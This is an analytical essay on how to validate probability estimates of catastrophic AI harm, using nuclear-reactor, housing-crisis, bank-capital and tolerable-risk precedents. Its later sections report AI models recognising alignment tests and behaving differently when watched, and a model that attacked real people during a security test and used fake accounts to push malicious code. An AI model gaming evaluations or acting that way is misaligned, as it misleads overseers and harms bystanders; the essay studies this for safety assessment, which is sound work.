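The argument can fail if its list of routes to catastrophe is incomplete. If the estimates for the listed routes are correct and the routes do not overlap, the total risk is at least their sum, because any missing route adds to it.

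Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where researchers have catalogued attacks for years. The lack of criteria matters most for a claim that a system is safe. Suppose the listed scenarios have a total probability of 0.8 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the missing scenarios add 0.5 in 1,000, the true total is 1.3 in 1,000 and the safety claim is false. The same omission may not change a choice between two safeguards. If one removes 0.3 in 1,000 from the listed total and the other removes 0.2, the first is still better, provided that neither affects the missing scenarios.

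That condition can fail if the weaker safeguard is a general one, such as the ability to shut the AI model down quickly. It might also remove 0.2 from the missing routes, which would bring its total to 0.4 and make it the better choice. An incomplete list therefore tends to favour narrow safeguards against dangers that people have already described.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI developers blur this distinction. They reviewed five companies' published safety frameworks from early 2025 and argue that "we have addressed all the pathways we know of" is a much weaker claim than having addressed all the important ones. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had evaluated every substantial threat, but set aside highly persuasive AI as not yet understood well enough. None of the five frameworks provided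 for estimating the probability of known or unknown pathways. They published the review through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but their argument about unknown pathways doesn't depend on that view.

They want developers to put a number on what they may have missed, even if it is a guess. Incident records offer a slightly better starting point. Suppose a validator sorts 100 incidents by route and finds that eight routes occur only once. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical rule, then gives a chance of about 8 per cent that the next incident will follow a new route. This figure applies to incidents like those in the record, and catastrophes may well follow unfamiliar routes more often. It is therefore better evidence that the list of routes is incomplete than of how much risk is missing. A validator who adds an allowance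 for missing routes should also lower the estimated chance that the argument fails, to avoid counting the same omission twice.

### The reactor estimate of 1975

The best reply to these doubts is that engineers have estimated the probability of an unprecedented disaster before, by breaking it into steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. US commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the formula for clean records, the upper bound from that record was 1.5 per cent per reactor per year at 95 per cent confidence, about 300 times the study's figure. The AI developer's claim is in a similar position, about 500 times lower than its own bound.

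The study took 60 people three years. They used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, then fault trees to work out how often each safety system would fail. Nobody had data on the failure of whole systems, but records existed for pumps, valves, operators and maintenance crews.

Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor accident had gone badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that General Electric worked on the problem from 1953 and admitted failure in 1964, partly because its staff had trouble imagining every path to an accident. In the 1960s a contractor estimated yearly probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. Officials blamed these absurdly low figures on the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause, such as two pumps that break because the same crew maintained both incorrectly.

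In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. With 50 to 100 US reactors running, the 1975 estimate implied only about a 1 to 2 per cent chance of a core melt in the years up to then. Worldwide, Sornette and colleagues count three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. The 1975 estimate implies fewer than one, so the observed rate is roughly four to ten times the predicted rate.

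So few accidents can support only a tentative conclusion. If the study's figure were correct for every reactor in the world, three or more events would occur by chance between 1 and 4 per cent of the time. But Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study didn't cover. If Chernobyl is excluded and Fukushima is counted as one event, the chance of a record at least this bad is between 9 and 17 per cent. The partial melting at Three Mile Island may also be a milder event than the study's figure was meant to cover. An error of up to ten times is large, but the contractor's figures had been wrong by at least thousands of times.

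The study did worse on the size of accidents. Sornette and colleagues found that predictions of this kind understated the frequency of nuclear events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Part of that gap may exist because the study's property figures left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacement power, whereas the later database included lost production. Even so, the finding should worry an AI developer, whose weakest factor is the chance that a completed attack causes enough harm to pass the SB 53 threshold.

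In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis found that the Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainties and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the original peer review inadequate. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later partly restored the study's reputation. Pumps failed there, and the reactor then lost cooling water through a valve that stayed open. The study had identified small leaks like this as more important than people thought. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with finding the weaknesses behind the accident. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or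 less right".

Fukushima suggests that verdict was too generous. People knew the steps that could lead to such an accident but underestimated how one cause could link them. The study had identified a total loss of electrical power as an important route to a melted core, and that is how the reactors there lost their cooling. But analysts normally assessed one reactor at a time, as Sornette and colleagues note, and a single tsunami disabled several.

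The reactor study acknowledged that its list of accidents could not be proved complete, but there were physical reasons to think that little was missing. The analysts knew where the radioactive material was, that a large release required the fuel to melt, and what could melt it. Touzet and colleagues explain why AI developers have nothing similar. Engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, while an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, and its developers have no blueprint of its internal logic. Nor does any single event, like the melting of fuel, have to precede every AI catastrophe. The reactor study therefore supports estimating the probability of a well-defined attack from its steps, but gives much less support to a figure for every way an AI model might contribute to disaster.

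### The fall in US house prices

Banks also suffered an unprecedented loss when house prices began falling across the United States in 2006. Prices had fallen in some regions before, but lenders had no recent experience of a nationwide fall.

The risk models did better than their reputation suggests. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) separate two questions: how many more borrowers lose their homes when house prices fall, and how likely prices are to fall. To test the first, they forecast defaults on subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) using only data available up to 2004. When they added the house prices that later occurred, the forecasts showed a large rise in foreclosures, even though almost all of the loans in the data were made while prices were rising. The forecasts were often too low, but they still gave ample warning.

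In August 2005 a large investment bank calculated that a typical package of subprime loans would lose 17 per cent in a "meltdown", in which house prices fell by 5 per cent. That was close to the 18.3 per cent loss that market prices later implied, but the bank had given the meltdown only a 5 per cent chance. One crash doesn't prove that probability wrong, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. It does show that an accurate estimate of losses was of little use when the probability rested on judgement.

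Validators could have found better evidence. A Massachusetts dataset covered homeowners from the late 1980s, including a period of falling prices, but Gerardi and colleagues found no sign that the industry used it widely. The usual data tracked loans instead of owners, which hid some of the danger because a family that refinanced twice and then lost its home appeared as two successful loans and one default.

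The government's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had different faults. In 2002 three prominent economists concluded that companies able to pass it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency, but this held only if the test was sound. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, shows that it wasn't. The regulator estimated its risk model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it while the rule was in force. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times the forecast. For its worst case, the regulator used the path of house prices in one southern region from 1984, which included a fall of 11 per cent but had prices rising for the first two and a half years. National prices actually fell 18 per cent. With an updated risk model and the true path of prices, the test would have shown by the end of 2006 that the companies had too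 little capital for these mortgages, almost two years before the government took them over.

Löffler (2009) instead argues that the traditional methods were good enough, and that either risk managers failed to use them or senior managers overruled the results. If he is right, the banks lacked effective challenge, which a validator with influence could have provided without any new technique.

No validator could have proved in 2005 how likely the meltdown was, but the investment bank could have asked whether it would still want the loans if the probability were higher. At 5 per cent, the meltdown added 0.85 percentage points to the expected loss on the loans. At 20 per cent, it would have added 3.4. The AI developer needs to challenge its estimate of a 2 per cent chance that a completed attack passes the SB 53 threshold in the same way, however well it has tested its safeguards.

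## What follows when no reserve could absorb the loss?

The investment bank that gave a housing meltdown a 5 per cent chance could have protected itself without knowing the true probability, by holding fewer of the loans or more capital against them. An AI developer that doubts its own estimate may not have the option of holding more capital, because some catastrophes would cost more than any company could set aside.

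### What a bank's estimate is for

Banks use risk estimates mainly to decide how much capital to hold. A bank that meets the Basel standard still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing more than its capital, so supervisors expect some banks to fail. When one does, its shareholders lose their money, a deposit insurer protects most customers, and other banks take over much of the business. Supervisors and the surviving banks then study the failure and revise their risk models, so one bank's underestimate helps the others improve their estimates.

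An AI catastrophe could be too large for this to work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the subject, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. According to that paper, losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, while much larger losses, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure, would be almost uninsurable. It adds that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, the only kind of catastrophe that the hypothetical developer's four factors cover.

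Some developers could pay $20 billion themselves. Trout points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 Trout thought such a bill would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which was then valued at about $60 billion. But a high valuation is a poor reserve, because the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when the company needed to raise money.

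Most of the harm would also fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $250 million of damage a year. It would save the developer only $10 million a year, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

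Nuclear power has the same problem. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance it can get. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the damage itself. The country accepted that nobody could fully insure against the worst accident and relied on licences and inspections to make it unlikely.

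*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the term existential risk for anything that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. After such an event, nobody could use what happened to improve later risk models.

The SB 53 threshold covers everything from a $1 billion loss, which a large developer could pay from its own funds, to human extinction:

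| Size of catastrophe | Who could absorb it | How much of the banking approach still works |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to about $20 billion | The developer and its insurers, as far as money can compensate | Most of it, since an estimate can set a reserve or an insurance premium |
| Far above $20 billion, but survivable | Mainly governments and the victims | Survivors can revise their risk models, but a reserve would cover only part of the loss |
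| Terminal | Nobody | An estimate can help only with deciding whether to go ahead |

A developer should therefore state a separate probability for each row. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be far more alarming if half of it came from terminal events than if nearly all came from $2 billion cyberattacks. Trout argues that preventing the smaller catastrophes should also help prevent the terminal ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. That is plausible for a safeguard against a failure that could lead to either, such as an AI agent escaping its controls, but less plausible for a safeguard against ransomware.

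### Capital rules for AI developers

The most direct way to copy banks would be to make each developer hold capital in proportion to its misalignment risk, the risk that its AI models pursue aims it did not intend. A developer might have to set aside 2 per cent of its revenue for a narrow model whose outputs it can formally check, and 30 per cent for an autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

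At the higher rate, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would hold a reserve of $15 billion. That is 15 times the SB 53 damage threshold but only 3 per cent of a $500 billion loss, so for the largest catastrophes the rule would matter mainly as an incentive. If shareholders want a return of 12 per cent and the reserve earns 4 per cent, holding it costs them $1.2 billion a year. At the lower reserve rate of 2 per cent, the annual cost would be $80 million. The developer could therefore save about $1.1 billion a year by making its AI model easy enough to check that it qualifies for the lower rate.

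Trout doubts that reserves would change much. Even if OpenAI or xAI had to hold $20 billion or $80 billion in cash at all times, Trout expects their chief executives would behave much as they do now, because they believe they are in a race that could decide humanity's future. This is a guess about two people, as Trout more or less admits, and it assumes a fixed reserve. A reserve that shrank as risk fell would give a company a financial reason to make its AI model safer, which a fixed reserve doesn't, because it costs the same however safe the model is.

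However, developers could earn the reward through anything that lowers the measured risk, and banks that used their own models of operational risk had the same incentive. A developer could qualify for the lower rate by proving thousands of trivial outputs correct while leaving the dangerous ones unchecked. A validator would have to confirm that the measure was related to the chance of catastrophe before anyone used it to set capital.

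### Mehta's three buffer measures

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) keeps the idea of a buffer but replaces the money with restrictions on how a developer may use an AI model. Macroprudential rules address risks that build up across an industry, such as many banks lending against the same overpriced housing market. Mehta's scheme covers AI models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than released models and face fewer rules.

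Its first layer is a reporting system. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send findings, such as a new hacking ability or a stolen AI model, to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to one of four working groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, for example by cutting an AI model off from the network. Because the clearinghouse would receive reports from every developer, it could notice if the same trick defeated two companies' safeguards in the same month. No US agency currently has the power to demand such reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary trial first.

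The second layer uses three measures to decide how strict the restrictions should be. Mehta illustrates them with an invented research agent called Model X:

| Measure | What it should capture | Calculation | Model X | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) | How much harm a misaligned AI model could do | Training computation × autonomy × reach | 6.4 × 10^25 | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
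| Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) | How thoroughly experts have attacked it | Sum of hours × independence × access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) | How consistently it behaves safely under pressure | Score from 0 to 1 on a standard set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

For ECAR, the evaluator scores autonomy and reach from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the industry's most autonomous or most widely used AI system. Model X took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Multiplying that by the best estimates of its scores, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, gives 3.15 × 10^25, which is below the strictest tier. But the developer disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the scores have wide ranges, and Mehta uses the top of each. Those values, 0.85 and 0.25, put Model X in the strictest tier. A developer can reduce this margin of conservatism by disclosing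 more.

CRTH gives less weight to hours of testing by the developer's staff than by outsiders, and less to hours by testers with limited access than by those who can inspect the AI model's internals. The developer's own team spent 1,200 hours testing Model X, which an independence weight of 0.3 reduces to 360. A government institute's 80 hours count as 32 because its access was restricted.

Because Model X falls short on all three measures, its developer would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the company's software, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta would also tighten the requirements across the industry whenever AI capabilities were advancing unusually fast, just as bank supervisors can require more capital during a lending boom.

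Mehta chose all the limits and access weights for illustration and would use a trial to set real ones. Trained evaluators would score autonomy and reach from a standard table, so that two evaluators would give the same AI model the same score. Each developer would publish the ECAR based on these standard scores next to its own. The Basel rules have a similar check on banks that use their own risk models. These banks' risk-weighted assets (the total used to set their capital requirement) cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. Staged incidents, such as an employee stealing an AI model, would then show whether the restrictions helped people respond faster.

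Those exercises could test the response, but they could not establish what level of ECAR is dangerous. None of the three measures is a probability, and nobody knows how much the chance of catastrophe rises when ECAR doubles. If another company built an agent twice as autonomous as today's leader, Model X's autonomy score would halve and its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25. Model X would then leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer, unless the clearinghouse also lowered the limit. The developer could also reach 1,000 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours of testing by its own team and no further outside testing, although Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work.

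Mehta recognises that the scheme could create false assurance by resembling bank regulation without the conditions that make bank regulation work. One missing condition is a lender of last resort. A central bank can supply emergency cash when banks' buffers run out in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI system that is already out of control.

### Buffers that are not money

Bank capital can absorb a loss from any cause, including one that nobody predicted. An AI developer's alternatives to capital reduce the chance or size of a catastrophe, but each works only against certain causes.

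A developer can **withhold deployment** by limiting who may use an AI model or what it can do. If releasing the model only to vetted customers cut serious attempts at mass harm from ten a year to one, and nothing else changed, the developer's risk estimate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The real reduction might be smaller, because the attackers who got through vetting would probably be the most skilled.

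**Spare safeguards** are the closest equivalent to capital, because a developer can calculate how many it needs. The three safeguards in the earlier example miss 50, 40 and 50 per cent of serious attempts, so 10 per cent get past all of them, which is the most the claim of 1 in 1,000 allows. If the best one stopped working, the other two would together miss 25 per cent. To stay within the limit whichever of the three failed, the developer would need a fourth safeguard that misses no more than 40 per cent and is independent of the others. It would not help if thieves stole the AI model.

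Banks also have a buffer of time. Since the 2008 crisis, international rules have required large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. For an AI developer, the buffer is the time left to stop a problem after noticing it. If attackers need 30 days to carry out an attack after getting past the safeguards, and monitoring takes ten days to detect them, the developer and the police have 20 days to act. The developer can measure its detection time in drills, but it has to guess how long the attackers need.

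### From setting a reserve to giving permission

For terminal catastrophes, and for most of those far above $20 billion, the estimate helps someone decide whether the developer may train or release the AI model, not how large a reserve should be.

The Basel Committee's 2008 exercise suggested that a bank that misjudged the frequency of its worst losses by a factor of ten might still hold about half the capital it needed. A permit, however, is either granted or refused, so an error can reverse the decision. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, or 100 per 100,000 model-years. The AI model would pass on the developer's table of margins, which gave a total of 44, but fail on the calculation that allowed for a flawed argument, which gave 590.

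The validator's main question is therefore whether the true figure could plausibly be on the other side of the limit from the estimate. If every reasonable version of the estimate falls on the same side, the validator doesn't need a precise one. If the versions fall on different sides, as they do here, the regulator can attach conditions that make the answer matter less, such as limiting release to vetted customers.

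The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Wrongly stopping a safe AI model delays its benefits, perhaps including medical ones, and may help a less careful competitor, but the regulator can reverse the decision. Wrongly allowing a dangerous model could lead to a terminal catastrophe, which is irreversible. This difference is a strong reason to make the developer show that the risk is low, rather than making the regulator show that it is high.

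### What probability would be tolerable?

The bank standard of 1 in 1,000 a year is a poor guide here because it limits how often one bank runs out of capital, which can happen without anyone dying. Regulators of dangerous industries have had to set limits on deaths. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions, as its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains. HSE treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the lowest as broadly acceptable. For risks in between, a company has to keep reducing them until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

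HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. That number of deaths happens to be almost the same as the one in SB 53. The table's other limits on deaths come from Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations*, which gives them in lives per year. For one exposed person, that is the same as the yearly chance of death.

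| Who set the limit | What it limits | Highest tolerable yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | One bank losing more than its capital | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| HSE | Death of one person, large industrial plants | 1 in 10,000 |
| Netherlands | Death of one person, existing facilities | 1 in 100,000 |
| Netherlands | Death of one person, new facilities | 1 in 1,000,000 |
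| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Death of one person, nuclear facilities | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The developer's claim of 1 in 1,000, or 100 per 100,000, is five times HSE's limit of 20 per 100,000 for an accident that kills 50 people. The developer's best estimate of 14 per 100,000 is below that limit, but its total with margins, 44 per 100,000, is more than double the limit. The comparison is rough because the developer's figure also includes attacks that cause over $1 billion in damage without killing anyone.

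HSE's limit applies to a single accident at a single site, which people elsewhere would survive. If 100 frontier AI models each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 per cent a year. For terminal events, a limit has to cover all developers together, because there would be no recovery from even one.

The limit would also have to be very low. Fifty deaths with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 amount to an average of 0.01 deaths a year. For an event that killed all 8 billion people on Earth, the same average would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 billion. No validator could confirm such a figure, because the chance of a mistake in the argument for it would be millions of times higher. A regulator could reasonably accept a higher limit in return for large benefits, but that would be a political choice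 that no calculation could settle.

An AI developer that sets its own risk limit is deciding for people who share the danger but not the profits. British nuclear regulation offers a precedent for involving the public in that choice. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE then published a document on nuclear risks so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

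Developers have mostly set thresholds for what an AI model can do, not numerical limits on the probability of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that even the fuller frameworks recently published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached their limits, some citing competitors' behaviour. A numerical limit would achieve little if a developer could ignore it whenever a competitor did.

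Governments don't need a numerical limit to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security.

### Is a clean record evidence if nobody could have seen any other?

The fact that AI has never caused a terminal catastrophe is weak support for a high limit, because nobody would be alive to examine the record if it had. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this makes historical records misleadingly reassuring. They call the disasters that no observer could find in their own past the "anthropic shadow".

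Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural hazards and use a supervolcano as their example. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption in a given period, and life survives an eruption only 10 per cent of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 have one that life survives. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 1 in 11 has an eruption in its past. An observer who took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that records deserve no confidence for events that would certainly cause extinction.

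Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

The numbers show how. Suppose life has survived 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and an observer wants to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11:

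| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. An observer who considered only that row would choose 1 in 2, but the first row outweighs it. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same ratio one gets by treating eruptions as ordinary coin flips and ignoring the danger to life.

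Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian sees that Earth has had one eruption and still has life, and uses this as evidence in the normal way. People on Earth know the same facts, so they should reach the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute one premise, which concerns how to reason about chance when the outcome affects how many observers exist. The reply is still convincing, because the record is just as informative even though people could not have seen a different one.

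The way investigators choose whom to study can still bias their results. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who recruits ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This isn't evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were already 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Similarly, a regulator that examined only AI developers still in business would miss those that a disaster had bankrupted, so it should start from a list of every developer that ever released a frontier AI model.

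The philosophical dispute makes almost no difference to the claim of 1 in 1,000. If Thomas is right, four model-years without a terminal catastrophe are ordinary evidence, but far too little to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, those years are no evidence. Humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival would be much stronger evidence on Thomas's view, but only about natural dangers, since advanced AI has existed for almost none of that time.

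## Can an estimate stay valid when attackers adapt and AI changes within months?

Humanity's long survival is evidence about supervolcanoes partly because volcanoes don't respond to what people know about them. If a region has had ten eruptions in 10,000 years, a geologist can publish a rate of one per 1,000 years without changing the chance of another eruption. Every frequency estimate assumes that the process producing the events will continue as before once someone has measured it.

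Estimates often don't stay valid when the process they describe involves people. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, gives an example in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated all securities with the top credit rating, AAA, as low risk, whether they were company bonds or complicated packages of mortgage debt. Hsu argues that such categories can encourage behaviour that adds to the risk they hide. A bank that could sell a risky package as easily as a safe bond had a good reason to make more risky packages.

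An estimate of catastrophic AI risk could go wrong in a similar way, because attackers, the AI model being tested and the developer reporting the figure can all respond to being measured.

### Attackers look for the weakest route

Suppose there are ten ways to get past the hypothetical developer's safeguards. Nine work 5 per cent of the time, and the tenth, which splits a request across several accounts, works 55 per cent of the time. Testers who try all ten equally often will measure an average success rate of 10 per cent, the figure in the developer's estimate. But attackers have no reason to spread their attempts evenly. If they all learn about the tenth way and use it, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises from 1 in 1,000 to 10 × 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 180.

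The average is also a poor guide to which routes to repair. Closing one of the nine stronger routes would lower it from 10 to 9.5 per cent, but would make no difference to attackers who use the tenth. Reducing the tenth to 5 per cent would only halve the average, but it would cut those attackers' chance of success from 55 to 5 per cent.

Banks face this problem with fraud. When they put chips in payment cards, criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection. But everyday fraud is common enough for a bank to notice such a change quickly. If a bank usually sees 33 fraudulent payments a day and the number rises to 50, it would notice within a week, and could then update its estimate and block the new method.

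Large cyberattacks give banks much less feedback. A bank may go years between serious losses, and by then its estimate may be based on methods attackers have abandoned. FAIR, an established framework for quantifying cyber risk, combines the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss, much as the AI developer's formula does. Jackson and colleagues point out that such frameworks were designed for human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and that they cannot represent rapid changes in what AI can do.

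Attackers can also make an estimate wrong even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose five developers each face ten serious attempts a year. If four of them improve their safeguards and all the attackers move to the fifth, that developer will face 50 attempts a year, and its yearly chance of catastrophe will rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Its tests would show no change, because the success rate per attempt would still be 10 per cent.

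Most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed defence. Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to include adaptation, such as probabilities that change over time, rules for how defenders respond, or a simulation in which many attackers and defenders react to one another. All of these need more inputs, and the developer may not have them. To simulate the ten routes, for example, it would have to estimate how quickly attackers would find each one and how quickly it would notice that they had, and it has little data on either. The developer could instead keep the risk model simple and replace it often.

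### AI models that suspect a test

Developers may learn little from testing an AI model that can recognise a test, just as auditors learn little about a dishonest trader who knows which day they will visit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some AI models before their release. The subjects of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

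An AI model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that a judge model in Anthropic's own audits found signs that awareness of a test had shaped at least one of the AI model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour. A validator would need both estimates to correct a test result.

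Suppose a developer runs 500 tests and its AI model does nothing harmful in any of them. By the formula for clean records, the rate of harmful behaviour is at most 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 96 per cent of the runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they give an upper bound of 13.9 per cent. The higher bound matters only if suspicion changes the model's behaviour and is less common in ordinary use than in the tests. The developer needs evidence against at least one of those conditions before it can quote 0.6 per cent.

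Test awareness can also affect estimates of misuse. The developer assumed that its AI model fails to refuse 50 per cent of serious attempts. If the model refuses more often when a request looks like a test, the real failure rate might be 70 per cent. With the other two safeguards unchanged, 14 per cent of attempts would succeed, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 700.

The error can also go the other way, because an AI model may behave worse if it thinks that nobody real will suffer. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where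 it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the setting is simulated.

That advice implies that when a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour should raise the estimate, while good behaviour should lower it by less than it otherwise would. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training, which would justify a lower estimate, or because they recognised the test, which would not.

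A validator can partly measure how recognising a test changes an AI model's behaviour by giving the model two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from records of real use. If the model behaves the same way in both, its test results are more believable. But a more capable model might recognise the second version as a test too, so the validator needs to repeat the comparison for each new model.

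### When a developer gains from a low estimate

Banks, like AI developers, gain from low risk estimates when their own models help set how much capital they must hold, as Basel II allowed. Researchers have measured the results.

Germany let banks switch to their own risk models in stages, so *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) could compare loans covered by those models with loans still under the standard rules. The banks' models underestimated default probabilities by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans covered by the models defaulted more often and lost more money, yet they had significantly lower risk weights, so banks had to hold less capital against them.

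According to a summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, banks reported lower default probabilities for loans under their own models, with larger errors, even for the same company in the same year. The gap therefore does not seem to arise from the two groups of loans going to different kinds of company. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, so their prices seem to have included a risk that was missing from the figures they gave supervisors.

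*Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates that different banks made for the same borrower when they shared a large syndicated loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Across a portfolio, the difference in default probability could be as large as 1 percentage point, enough to improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33 per cent, for example from 9 to 12 per cent, without any new capital. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports that the effect was greater for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess, and an AI catastrophe has all three characteristics to an extreme degree.

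Trading desks, whose forecasts are the easiest to check, showed the same bias. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016) found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. The under-reporting was especially high when the whole financial system was at risk.

None of these studies supplies a correction factor for AI. A validator who added 0.5 percentage points to the developer's estimate of 0.1 per cent would get 0.6 per cent, while one who multiplied it by 1.5 would get 0.15 per cent. The bank studies give no reason to prefer either method. They show only that expert staff and regular supervision did not prevent the bias.

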